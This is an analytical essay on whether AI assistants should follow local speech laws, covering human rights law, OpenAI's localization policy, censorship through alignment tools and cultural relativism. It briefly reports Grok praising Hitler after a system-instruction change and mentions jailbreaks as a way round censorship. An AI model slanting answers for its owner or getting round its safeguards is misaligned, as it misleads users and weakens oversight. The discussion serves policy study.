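The entry on morals gives companies the most room to vary their rules by country. For example, an assistant could be more reserved about nudity in one country than in another. Benesch suggests that companies seek advice on such norms from local councils independent of the government. But the Human Rights Committee's limit still applies, so a restriction based on morals should not derive exclusively from a single tradition.

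Others doubt that companies can judge these matters at all. Kaye later wrote that companies, unlike governments, are not in a position to assess threats to public order (quoted in douek, 2021, *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*). The article also argues that companies have no particular competence in public health or morals. During the Covid-19 pandemic, even official guidance was sometimes contradictory.

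Di Stefano (2024), in *The "Limits" of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, replies that nobody has yet fully worked out how companies' responsibilities differ from states' duties, but that this doesn't make the framework unsuitable. Courts and other bodies have often extended human rights law through interpretation, for example by lowering the threshold for what counts as torture or degrading treatment. This is a fair answer to the claim that the law could never apply to companies, but it helps a company that has to write a rule now less.

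The objection is much weaker when a company is judging a government's demand, because the law and the aim are then the state's. The company might still have to decide whether a national security claim is genuine, but it can do that without gathering intelligence. If the state won't name a specific threat, which the test requires it to do, the company has good reason to object.

### Whether the test constrains anyone

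In the 2021 article, douek asks whether consulting human rights law would lead a platform's lawyer to adopt a policy that the company would not have adopted anyway, and argues that in most hard cases it would not. The sources of the law conflict. The EU's highest court has held that European law permits, and may sometimes require, filters that block content as users upload it, while the American Convention on Human Rights forbids prior restraint. The Guiding Principles also give companies no guidance on balancing one right against another, because they were written more with problems such as supply chains and labour conditions in mind.

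If the test permits several answers, a company can choose the one it prefers and call it respect for human rights. The article compares this to "bluewashing", in which companies use an association with the UN to improve their image without making costly changes. For example, Facebook published four assessments of its effects on human rights in developing countries. Together they were shorter than a single audit of its effects on civil rights in the United States, and most of their recommendations were common sense.

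Di Stefano replies that every body of law needs interpretation, and that human rights law at least provides a language for working out answers. The 2021 article partly supports this view, arguing that the test is useful because companies applying it have to give reasons, which outsiders can then criticise. But it notes that many constitutional systems use similar tests, so these benefits don't depend on human rights law. It also notes that companies that want global rules have no obvious better alternative.

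The article explicitly excludes government pressure from its critique. It says that human rights law is most forceful when companies use it to resist obvious abuses by states, and that it is often easier to decide whether a state has violated its obligations than what a company should do. In 2020 Facebook invoked human rights when it said it would challenge a Thai order to block a million-member group that had criticised the king, but it blocked the group in Thailand in the meantime.

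The danger of unearned legitimacy also extends to government demands. The Global Network Initiative began in 2008, after Yahoo and Google became involved in human rights violations in China. Its checks on member companies later failed to reveal how much data some of them were sharing with the US government. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and founding member, resigned in 2013. An AI company could likewise comply with a government's demand after announcing that it had assessed the demand against Article 19, without publishing any of its reasoning.

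### Who gets to decide

Dvoskin objects to the power the test gives experts, arguing that they are making political choices. Dvoskin cites the Black Pete case, where the Board acknowledged that the opposite conclusion was possible. The test's supporters present human rights law as an objective account of the global public interest, from which trained people can derive the right rule. On that view, there would be little need to ask the public. Dvoskin also argues that reading the Guiding Principles as requiring companies to align their content rules with international law is a recent invention that departs from the text.

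*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) extends a similar argument to AI companies and the "constitutions" some of them write for their models. Clear rules, published reasons and appeals can improve how a company uses its power. But they don't justify the company having that power, since no political community authorised it. Abiri would bring such rules under public law and give the people affected a way to contest them.

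Di Stefano answers the objection about the text by arguing that companies cannot respect a right without interpreting it, and that the treaties and their official interpretations are the natural place to start. That justifies consulting Article 19, but it does not show that a company must apply it exactly as a state would. Supporters can answer the objection about participation by pointing out that both Kaye and the Guiding Principles call for consulting the people affected. Without the test, company staff would still make the decisions, not the public, and Benesch says that a handful of American lawyers made most of the rules for social media.

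Consultation is hardest in the countries where it matters most, because people who could go to prison for criticising their government can't safely tell an AI company what they want to read about it. In such cases, the Guiding Principles recommend consulting independent experts instead, which raises Dvoskin's problem again.

This objection can be stronger when a company judges a government's demand than when it judges its own rule. If an elected parliament has debated and passed a law and a company's experts find it disproportionate, they are setting their judgement against a democratic decision. A company overrides nobody's vote by relaxing its own rule. The objection is much weaker when the government jails its critics, because the public had little say in the law either.

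### The company's own interests

Companies have reasons for limiting what appears on their services that are not among the five aims in Article 19(3). Facebook removed 35.7 million pieces of content containing adult nudity in three months of 2020. Article 19 would protect most such material from state restrictions, but if platforms had to carry all of it, along with spam and bullying, some would become almost unusable. In douek's view, it may also be good for companies to make different choices, so that users have a range of services. Calvet-Bademunt adds that AI companies may want restrictive policies to protect their reputations or avoid liability.

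Benesch replies that other industries have had to put the public interest ahead of some profits, such as by making safer cars and polluting less. She also notes that users and advertisers often want the same restrictions that the public interest supports. Human rights law does not give companies a right to free expression, although American constitutional law does. If Salib is right that an AI assistant's answers are nobody's speech, a company could not successfully claim them as its own speech even in the United States.

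A company's power and the kind of product it offers also matter. The free expression group ARTICLE 19 accepts that companies may adopt stricter rules to suit their own editorial choices, but would give dominant companies less freedom to do so. Calvet-Bademunt thinks a tool that posts comments automatically could reasonably have tighter rules than a private chatbot. A bank's customer-service assistant can refuse to discuss politics without depriving anyone of much, but the same refusal is harder to defend in a general-purpose assistant that millions of people use to look things up.

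When a government demands a restriction, the company's freedom to design its own product gives it a reason to resist rather than comply, because the order overrides the company's choices as well as its users' rights. The company's remaining reason to comply is commercial, usually to keep its access to the market. The Guiding Principles give this some weight. A company that is only linked to an abuse may consider how crucial the relationship is to its business, but the more severe the abuse, the sooner it needs to see change before deciding whether to end the relationship.

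## The case for following local law and values

Supporters of following restrictive local laws have better moral arguments than keeping access to a market, which is a weak one. A company that offers a service in a country is subject to its laws, just as a local business is. If the company objects to a law, it can lobby against it, challenge it in court or leave, but it has no authority to choose which laws apply to it.

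This argument is most persuasive in a democracy. Germany makes public denial of the Holocaust a crime, and German voters can change that law through their parliament. If an American company had its assistant write Holocaust denial for German users, it would be replacing those voters' judgement with its own. Even the UN Guiding Principles start from compliance with applicable law.

Where voters have no such power, the argument depends more on what happens to a company that disobeys. Governments can punish its local employees, who usually had no part in the decision. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny after the authorities threatened to prosecute their staff in Russia. A company has a serious duty to employees it has put at risk, but giving in shows a government that threats work. An AI company can avoid some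 of the danger by keeping its staff elsewhere, since an online assistant doesn't need a local office.

A limited service may also be better than none. Most requests to an assistant have nothing to do with politics, and a student who can't get help criticising the king still benefits from help with chemistry. If a company withdraws its assistant, the replacement might be worse. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites reports of state intervention in models, or of attempts to build models that follow the government's political agenda, in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran.

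This argument assumes that refusing the restrictions would leave people without an assistant, and that they would be worse off without one. But a government that threatens to block an assistant may later decide that its economy needs it. Albergotti also points out that people under strict censorship can turn to open models that run on their own computers. A limited service helps people only if they know about its limits. Someone who trusts an assistant's censored account of a protest could end up worse informed than someone who has no assistant and asks a neighbour.

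The remaining argument is that refusing to adapt an assistant doesn't make it neutral. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI accepts that deciding what is "helpful and safe" involves value judgements on which people will never all agree. Someone at the company has to make those judgements. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared a language model's answers to survey questions with the answers of people in many countries. By default, the model's answers tended to be closer to opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries. A company that uses the same default everywhere is therefore exporting particular values, even if it doesn't intend to.

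### Pluralistic alignment

Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, which raises the question of whose values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known account of how a model could serve people who disagree. It distinguishes three kinds of pluralistic model, shown in this table with illustrative examples.

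| Kind of model | What it does | Asked whether a country should keep its monarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralistic | Presents the range of reasonable answers | Sets out the main positions and the reasons for each |
| Steerably pluralistic | Adopts a particular perspective on request | Answers as a royalist or as a republican would |
| Distributionally pluralistic | Gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does | Gives royalist answers as often as the country's people do |

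The same paper gives evidence that standard alignment methods may make models less distributionally pluralistic. If so, a company trying to make its model better behaved could also make it less representative of the world.

Later work further supports this concern. For the PRISM dataset, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They found that different groups discuss different subjects and prefer different answers, so it matters which people a developer asks. Ball and Hackemann also treat the harm to underrepresented groups as established, and say it has prompted new methods for capturing a wider range of values.

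Adapting a model well is harder than showing that it needs adapting. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model to answer from a particular country's perspective, its answers moved towards opinions in that country but sometimes relied on harmful stereotypes. When they translated the questions into another language, the answers weren't reliably closest to the views of that language's speakers.

This is a good case for adaptation but a much weaker one for restrictions. Pluralistic alignment is about people's values, which a law may not reflect. Some Thais want to criticise their king, so a model that matched Thai opinion would sometimes criticise him, which Thai law forbids. An Overton pluralistic model would also have to describe the critics' position. Only a steerable model is suited to giving a single official line, and its answers would depend on who steers it.

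An AI assistant can often respect local values without withholding anything. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. A good answer explains why communities value jirgas and also mentions criticism that some of their rulings conflict with human rights standards. OpenAI considers an answer that just recommends replacing jirgas with modern courts a violation.

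### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI set out its policy on local versions, which it calls localization, on 6 February 2026. Its stated goal covers local languages and accents, local laws, and cultural norms and values. OpenAI argues that only a few countries can develop the most advanced models, so most need a way to adapt somebody else's. It says governments have consistently asked for "sovereign AI" that they can build with the company, rather than a translated product.

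The only pilot OpenAI names is a version of ChatGPT Edu for students in Estonia, which follows the local curriculum and teaching approaches. Nothing in OpenAI's description involves withholding information, so the pilot shows that localization can be harmless, but it does not test any of the promises that matter for political speech.

Some of those promises apply to every deployment, including versions made with governments. These "red-line principles" rule out using the models for persecution or mass surveillance. They also rule out "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", undermining human autonomy, and eroding participation in civic processes. An assistant that helped the police identify dissidents would clearly violate these principles. It is less clear whether an assistant that declines to discuss an opposition party erodes participation in civic processes, and OpenAI does not define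 that phrase.

OpenAI's more specific promises cover only products that it offers directly to consumers. In those products, it promises not to change the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires OpenAI to omit something, it will tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. It will also identify any information it adds.

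The notice is probably the most useful part of the policy. It turns an omission into something closer to an open refusal. It would also let journalists and researchers collect examples and compare them with the law OpenAI cites. However, the policy does not cover what happens if a government also forbids the notice.

OpenAI says localization cannot change the balance of an answer, but leaving out facts that a law prohibits can easily do so. The Model Spec helps explain this apparent contradiction. It gives each rule a level of authority: "root" rules, which nobody can override in a conversation; "system" rules, which only OpenAI can change; and then developer, user and guideline rules, which are progressively easier to override. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI promises that localization in its consumer products will never override anything above the guideline level, "except as it relates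 to legal compliance". The February policy repeats the promise but omits the exception. The natural reading is that the promise about balance limits changes OpenAI makes for cultural or commercial reasons. When a law requires an omission, the user gets a notice instead.

The wording leaves another gap. The promise protects the rule that the model should take an objective point of view, because that rule is at the user level, but it does not protect the rule called "No topic is off limits", which is only a guideline. Under that guideline, OpenAI says that a model should describe the 1989 Tiananmen massacre instead of changing the subject. If the promise is read literally, a local version could set the guideline aside even where no law required it. The gap is limited because, under a separate user-level rule, the model must not mislead people by deliberately withholding important information.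 A local version might therefore openly decline to discuss Tiananmen, but it could not describe the square as a tourist site and leave out the killings.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since publishing the localization policy. The August 2026 changes included updated guidance on teenagers and false premises, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) does not mention localization among them. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the current version, dated 29 October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation.

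Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the red-line principles unchanged. The exception for legal compliance and the limits on the consumer promises are both in that part of the document, so they still stand. Mowshowitz also found that OpenAI's description of the purpose of root rules now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of "applicable laws" and less on preventing physical harm. The older version already mentioned violations of law, but the new emphasis favours the view that an assistant should follow local rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the new version also has a section on following social norms. Objectivity remains the default unless someone asks the model to take a side.

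This table shows which promises reach which users:

| Promise | ChatGPT for consumers | Developers' products and organisations' subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| No use for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation | Applies | Applies |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | Applies | Encouraged, not required |
| Localization does not override rules above the guideline level | Applies, except for legal compliance | Encouraged, not required |
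| Openness about significant adaptations | Applies, with a notice in each response when the law requires an omission | Encouraged, not required |

OpenAI defends the distinction by saying that these principles may not make sense for every business, and that users can always get a transparent experience from its consumer products. This defense is reasonable for a shop's chatbot, but it doesn't help people in a country that blocks the consumer products, or pupils whose school allows only its own chatbot.

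OpenAI also promises that in products such as ChatGPT it will never use system instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity. This commitment is useful, but post-training and filters can change answers in the same way, and OpenAI points out that the Model Spec describes the model rather than the whole product. The company also concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Some failures occur because training lags behind new rules or generalises in unexpected ways, so a slanted answer doesn't prove that OpenAI has broken a promise.

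### The version for the Emirati government

The project with the Abu Dhabi company G42 is a harder test than Estonia. Albergotti reported it in Semafor on the day OpenAI published its localization policy, drawing on two kinds of source that support different claims.

OpenAI officials confirmed that the fine-tuned version is for use by the country's government. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said it will accommodate the local political outlook and speech restrictions. Just one such person said the client hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line, and it is unclear whether OpenAI agreed to this. In February 2026 the details were still under discussion, and even the content restrictions were only a possibility.

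The global version of ChatGPT is to remain available in the UAE. To illustrate the notice promised for that version, Albergotti imagines a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content. A user there who asked about gay rights might get a message that the request violates local law. Whether or not such a law is defensible, the user would at least know from the notice who was responsible for the missing answer.

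OpenAI's consumer promises probably would not cover a version for government use, so OpenAI would not have promised to notify that version's users. The Model Spec also gives organisations that build on OpenAI's models considerable freedom. In one example, the model follows a developer's instruction to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, but says that some kinds of intentional deception break its usage policies. If a ministry has the same freedom as any other customer, it could ask for a royalist assistant on similar terms.

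How much it matters that an assistant follows a government's line depends on who uses it. Civil servants who draft speeches for a monarchy already expect to follow its line, and a tool that helps them do so takes little away from the public. The same assistant would be much more troubling on a public website where citizens ask about their rights. If it systematically misled them, the red line against manipulation would apply, regardless of the product's label in the contract.

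OpenAI also has money at stake in Abu Dhabi. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, and Albergotti writes that Emirati money could be crucial to OpenAI's efforts to raise another $50 billion. These ties make it harder to trust OpenAI as the only judge of how far it should accommodate the UAE government, though they don't show that the company has compromised its principles.

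### Other developers

Other companies' published commitments are harder to apply to a local restriction. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement, while OpenAI relies on rules. Mowshowitz thinks this contrast has widened. One relevant protection in the constitution is that Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so that they can seek help elsewhere. This applies whatever a business customer instructs. It is less informative than OpenAI's notice, which includes a reason, but it covers products that other businesses build.

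Google's AI Principles, revised in February 2025, refer to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Meta's corporate human rights policy of 2021 commits it to the UN Guiding Principles. Both commitments are too general for a user in Abu Dhabi to predict how an assistant would answer a question about the monarchy.

A developer's conduct can also matter more than its policies. Ball and Hackemann describe how Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from Grok, his company xAI's assistant, on subjects such as left-wing violence. The model's tone soon changed, apparently because of a new system instruction. Some of the updates also led Grok to praise Hitler. No government had demanded these changes, so an assistant that ignores local law can still follow its owner's politics.

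### The censor's toolkit

The most serious technical objection to adapting models to local norms is that a company that builds good tools for doing so also builds good tools for censorship. Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment methods are "dual-use", meaning they serve harmful purposes as well as beneficial ones. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions by showing it examples of such requests and of proper refusals. The developer can use the same procedure to train the model to refuse questions about a massacre.

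China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe". Developers must also prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model has to refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Except for the subject matter, this testing is close to ordinary safety work.

System instructions and filters are cheap and take effect at once, but they leave the model's knowledge intact. Post-training makes a lasting change, though skilled users can sometimes get around it. Filtering the original training data costs the most and prevents the model from learning the removed facts. A government that wants a local version can therefore start cheaply and demand changes to the model itself later.

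Ball and Hackemann worry that companies will apply the strictest country's rules to everyone to avoid the expense of separate versions. Supporters of local law can partly answer this concern, because cheap and precise adaptation lets a company satisfy one government without changing its answers elsewhere. But the same precision makes the next demand easier to comply with, and a company that has already built a national version can no longer tell a government that its request is technically impossible.

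The objection also exposes a weakness in the position. If local law is the only standard, there is no basis for treating Germany's ban on Holocaust denial differently from China's list of forbidden questions. Ball and Hackemann accept that societies disagree about where free speech ends. They still count a use of alignment as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. Someone who wants to follow the German law but not the Chinese one needs a standard like this from outside local law.

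Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that their warning is exaggerated because governments have other means of censorship and can ban a model, as China has done with Western ones. Governments do have these options, but a ban is visible and deprives the country of the technology's benefits. A tuned assistant lets a government keep those benefits while hiding much of the censorship, so better tools could make censorship more attractive even to governments that can already impose bans.

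The sceptics add that constitutions and independent courts protect people in democracies, and that European law requires companies to address manipulation and other systemic risks. Ball and Hackemann reply that these protections depend on states having the will and the technical ability to enforce them. They note that in the United States, the constitution would probably stop the government from ordering censorship but might protect a private company that slants its own model.

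The other reply is that researchers should stop working on alignment. Its supporters argue that adults should decide for themselves what to read, and that nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for dangerous content. Some would even welcome jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's restrictions, as a safeguard for people living under censorship. Ball and Hackemann reject this reply because poorly aligned models also cause harm. They cite reported suicides and the risk that criminals and terrorists will use unprotected models, and they expect the danger to grow as AI systems act with less supervision.

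They propose instead that developers open their alignment data and policies to independent auditors, and that countries avoid depending on a single provider. Since some companies and governments will never cooperate, they also want standard tests for suppressed information that need only a model's answers. Existing tests mostly cover narrow subjects, such as Chinese censorship or historical figures. Broader tests would let outsiders ask a local version of ChatGPT and the global version the same questions, and check whether the balance of facts had stayed the same.

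## The cultural relativist critique

Cultural relativists doubt that any standard outside a country's own culture is valid for judging its restrictions, or that outsiders are entitled to apply one. If they are right, an AI company that checks a Thai or Emirati restriction against Article 19 is only judging one culture by the rules of another.

### Three claims

Cultural relativism covers three claims that people often run together:

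- Moral codes differ between societies.
- No moral code is valid across cultures, so an act can be right or wrong only by the standards of some society.
- Outsiders should not impose their moral code on others.

Almost everyone accepts that moral codes differ between societies. This doesn't show that no code is valid across cultures, because people can disagree about a question that has an answer. Even if no code were valid everywhere, it wouldn't follow that everyone must leave other societies alone, because a society whose own code favoured conquest would have no reason to refrain from it.

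A critic of the human rights position needs only the claim about imposition and a reason to believe it. The reason could be respect for people's ways of life, the record of colonial rule, or how little outsiders know about the places they want to change. All of these are compatible with thinking that torture is wrong everywhere. The claim that no code is valid across cultures is much stronger, and it makes the critic's position harder to defend.

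### The anthropologists' warning of 1947

In 1947 a UN commission was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the non-binding list of rights that preceded the ICCPR. The American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) asked how the declaration could apply to all human beings without merely restating the values of Western Europe and America.

The argument has three steps. First, people absorb their society's moral values so early and so subtly that they rarely notice, and they develop as individuals only through their culture, so respecting individuals means respecting their cultures. Second, science has found no technique for ranking cultures. Third, standards are therefore relative to the culture that produced them, and a declaration based on one culture's beliefs will apply less well to everyone else. The anthropologists had in mind the recent history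 of Europeans and Americans using their supposed superiority to justify exploiting millions of people and denying them control of their own affairs.

This fits an assistant built abroad rather well. Its developers learned their values without noticing, as everyone does, so they may mistake a local assumption for common sense. An assistant that keeps telling users in another country to put themselves before their parents is judging a way of life on behalf of a powerful foreign company.

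The statement offers much less support to a government that wants to restrict the assistant. According to the Association, a people's political system is only a small part of its culture, and where a government denies its citizens a say, people may appeal to underlying cultural values to restrain it. A ministry that orders an assistant to stay silent about a protest therefore can't claim the statement's support merely because it is part of the government.

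In the 1972 book *Morality*, the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that this kind of relativism is inconsistent. Its supporters hold that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and conclude that it is wrong for one society to interfere with another. But they want that "wrong" to apply to every society, which their premise rules out. The 1947 statement has the same flaw. The anthropologists treated all standards as relative, yet called for "world-wide standards of freedom and justice", based on the principle that people are free only when they live as their society defines freedom.

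Williams's objection shows that tolerance doesn't follow from relativism, but tolerance may still be right. Someone can oppose imposing values on other societies because of the harm it has done, and openly say that this is a moral claim meant for everyone. But they have then accepted one universal standard and have to explain why there are no others. If the reason for tolerance is respect for people, jailing someone for a joke about a king seems to violate that respect too.

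The American Anthropological Association later changed its position. Its *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999) takes the Universal Declaration as its baseline. The association accepted a responsibility to protest when any society denies people the chance to realise their "capacity for culture". Under the declaration, people may live by their culture and change it, so long as they don't diminish the same capacity in others.

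The reversal was only partial. The American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* reaffirms the 1999 commitment but also says that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation of these rights on another. The Association gave up the idea that each society's definition of freedom is final, but kept its objection to imposition. A professional body's vote can't settle a philosophical question, but this one shows that people who study cultural differences for a living can take them seriously without rejecting universal rights.

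### The Bangkok Declaration and Singapore's defence of it

Asian governments made a similar argument in the *Bangkok Declaration* (1993), adopted at a meeting to prepare for a world conference on human rights in Vienna. In paragraph 8, they accepted that human rights are "universal in nature" but added that countries must consider these rights in the context of evolving norms, "bearing in mind the significance of national and regional particularities" and of different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. Paragraph 7 rules out any justification for violating human rights. The governments also insisted on non-interference in their internal affairs, which is a claim about sovereignty more than culture.

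*An East Asian Approach to Human Rights* (Kausikan, 1996) defended paragraph 8 as a simple description of reality. Bilahari Kausikan, who was then Singapore's ambassador to the UN but was writing in a personal capacity, rejects culture as an excuse for gross abuses because murder is murder anywhere and no country claims torture as part of its heritage. But he thinks fewer rights are truly universal than many people assert. For most rights, countries agree on the principle but disagree about what it means. Western countries disagree too. Many European countries have a state church, for example, and nobody concludes that their citizens lack freedom of religion.

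Kausikan also points out that norms change, and not always in a liberal direction. Western states, for instance, had been narrowing the right to asylum. His best argument is that Singaporeans should decide whether to run political experiments in Singapore, because they bear the risk. If outsiders somehow forced Singapore to permit racist speech and unrestrained attacks on its institutions, and racial tension then wrecked its economy, those outsiders would not support the country for decades afterwards.

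The same argument applies to an AI company in California. If its assistant wrote inflammatory leaflets in a country with a history of ethnic riots, the company's staff would be far from any violence that followed. They would probably also be worse than local people at recognizing dangerous phrases. A foreign company therefore has good reason to take local warnings about incitement seriously. The human rights position already allows for this, because the danger of a text depends on its context.

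Kausikan's own example is harder to defend. In October 1994 Christopher Lingle, an American academic in Singapore, wrote in the *International Herald Tribune* about "intolerant regimes in the region", some of which relied on "a compliant judiciary to bankrupt opposition politicians". Lingle did not name Singapore, but its courts convicted and fined him and the newspaper for contempt. Kausikan argues that Singapore has decided to protect public faith in its key institutions, and that citizens who disagree can change the government at an election but have not done so.

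But Lingle's allegation was about whether opposition politicians could compete at all. If it was true of Singapore, election results there would be weaker evidence of what voters wanted, and the contempt law would have kept voters from learning the reason. An argument that relies on voters' consent can't easily justify withholding information they need to give or refuse that consent. The same problem arises when a government tells an assistant not to discuss the courts, the election commission or the opposition.

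Kausikan proposes that countries concentrate on a small core of rights that all of them must accept, whatever their culture. He suggests that this core consist of the ICCPR rights that states may not suspend even in an emergency, and perhaps a right to development. The treaty's list includes freedom from torture and slavery, and freedom of thought, conscience and religion, but not freedom of expression (Article 19). Kausikan's core would therefore leave most restrictions on AI assistants to each country's judgement.

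### Who speaks for a culture

Walsh (1993), in *Report on the Bangkok Preparatory Meetings*, describes how non-governmental organisations from across Asia met in Bangkok just before the governments did and adopted their own declaration. It stated that universal human rights standards "are rooted in many cultures", and that nobody should tolerate cultural practices that violate those standards. More than 100 of these organisations then attended the governments' meeting. The governments also disagreed among themselves. Japan did not accept that expressing concern about grave violations was interference, and Thailand and the Philippines also took more liberal positions.

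Walsh worked for an Australian aid organisation and clearly sided with the activists, calling the governments' text a manifesto more about states' rights than human rights. Nobody had elected the activists either. Five years later, Asian campaigners adopted a "peoples' charter", *Our Common Humanity* (1998), in the South Korean city of Kwangju. The charter begins with the abuses of colonial rule, then covers the exploitation and oppression that continued after it. So opposing colonialism did not commit the campaigners to defending their own governments. Kausikan admits that people within Asian countries also disagree about human rights, and that he is giving only one Asian point of view.

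In *Human Rights and Asian Values*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) challenges the idea that there is a single Asian view to defend. Asia has about 60% of the world's people, and Sen finds no values that they all share and that set them apart from everyone else. He also objects to the usual comparison of Asia with the West, which reads modern liberty back into the Western past. Aristotle, for example, valued freedom but not for women or slaves. Sen thinks it is fairer to look for parts of the modern idea, such as the value of freedom or of tolerance, and he finds these in Asian writing as well.

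Sen argues that authoritarian ideas in a tradition prove little unless the tradition lacks ideas of freedom, and Asian traditions contain such ideas. When asked how to serve a prince, Confucius replied, "Tell him the truth even if it offends him." He also thought that a son should cover up for a father who steals a sheep, so loyalty to family could outweigh obedience to the state. Sen doesn't claim that Confucius was a democrat. In the third century BC, the Indian emperor Ashoka had inscriptions carved that urged tolerance of all sects.

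Sen's evidence is a good answer to anyone who justifies restrictions by saying that free speech is foreign to Asia. It is weaker support for Article 19, because it doesn't show that a tradition supports the three-part test. Sen quotes an edict against disparaging other sects without reason, which is close to what modern governments say when they ban insults to religion. Ancient texts also can't show what people in a country believe now.

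Opinion surveys offer a more direct, if rough, answer. In 2015 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked about 40,000 people in 38 countries which kinds of statement people should be able to make in public. Across the countries, a median of 80% would allow criticism of the government's policies, but a median of only 35% would allow statements offensive to their own religion or beliefs. A 33-country survey published by The Future of Free Speech in 2025 found that support for free speech varied widely between countries and was highest in Norway and Denmark.

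These results pose a problem for governments that defend bans on political criticism as local values. They also complicate the human rights position, since many people would accept limits on offending religion that the UN Human Rights Committee generally rejects. Human rights supporters can reply that a right is meant to protect people whom the majority would silence, but they can't also claim that the public agrees with them on every point.

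Surveys can be less reliable in repressive countries, where people may give pollsters the safe answer. Fear of punishment also affects conversations, newspapers and elections. A government that punishes dissent suppresses much of the evidence about what its people value, which makes its claim to be protecting their culture harder to check. Restrictions on political speech differ in this way from rules about nudity, for example, which leave people free to argue for changing them.

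### Mutua's savages, victims and saviours

The legal scholar Makau Mutua focuses more on the story that human rights advocates tell than on whether values differ. *Savages, Victims, and Saviors* (Mutua, 2001) describes three roles in this story. The savage appears to be an abusive state but is really the culture behind it. The victim is helpless and innocent. The saviour appears to be the UN, a Western government or a charity, but is ultimately a set of liberal norms from the West. American University's *Rethinking Human Rights Politics* (2025) gives the example of American leaders who highlighted the plight of Afghan women.

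Mutua objects to this story for three reasons. It continues the colonial habit of casting some peoples as superior and others as subordinate, and leaves out the anti-slavery and anti-colonial struggles that also fought for human dignity. Its goal is to turn other societies into copies of the West instead of letting cultures learn from each other. And its arrogance makes human rights less persuasive where they most need support. Serbs, for example, may have sympathised with their former president Slobodan Milošević, accused of war crimes, partly because they felt the West had stigmatised him.

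An American AI company that defies a foreign government could easily cast itself in Mutua's story, with the government as the savage, its citizens as the victims and the chatbot as their savior. This would flatter the company, but it might backfire by helping the government portray local critics as foreign agents. Mutua's argument suggests that the company should publish the government's order and let local lawyers and journalists make the case against it, where they can do so safely.

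However, the critique does not imply that the company should comply. Mutua says that the rhetoric does not affect the substance of a judgement, so an accusation can be true even if the accuser is arrogant. In the abstract of the same article, Mutua calls for a truly universal and multicultural body of human rights, not for abandoning the project. Complying can also be condescending. When Claude wrote protest flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III but not against the King of Thailand, it offered a Thai dissident less help than it offered an American or British one.

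### Whether assistants carry Western values

If human rights are a Western ideology, we might expect assistants built in the West to apply it everywhere. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested how 11 models judge governments that restrict rights. They used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios covering 24 articles of the Universal Declaration. Half the restrictions were mild and half severe, and the scenarios were set in ordinary times, civil unrest or a natural disaster. They then machine-translated the scenarios into seven other languages, for a total of 1,152. The models answered each in a paragraph, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

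The models were least willing to endorse restrictions in English and most willing in Chinese and Hindi. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, went from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi. The researchers repeated the test in four languages with scenarios drawn from the European Convention on Human Rights. These are some of the average scores:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.07 | 2.55 |
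| GPT-4o | 2.82 | 3.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.11 | 3.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.45 | 3.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.85 | 4.32 |
| Average of all 11 models | 2.85 | 3.39 |

The study does not establish that the models adopt the values of whoever speaks the language, because it did not compare their answers with the views of Chinese or Hindi speakers, who live under very different political systems. The translations were also imperfect. One Chinese scenario describes a hurricane that left regions without "power", using a word for political authority instead of electricity. The choice of model also mattered at least as much as the language. Claude Sonnet 4 was less willing to endorse restrictions in Chinese than DeepSeek V3 was in English.

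Instructions mattered far more than either. Samway and colleagues told the models to act as staunch defenders of either individual rights or government authority. In English, this moved the average score by 3.10 points on a scale that spans 4 points. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most resistant, scoring 2.4 even when told to defend the government. Most of these models gave no stable position for a culture to shape, and an operator's system instruction could have reversed their answers.

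People also differed more than languages did. Four computer science students rated 20 of the English scenarios for comparison. Their individual averages ran from 2.10 to 3.60, and pairs of students gave the same rating only 21% of the time. The sample is tiny, but their disagreement is a reason not to treat the average answer in a language as the view of everyone who speaks it.

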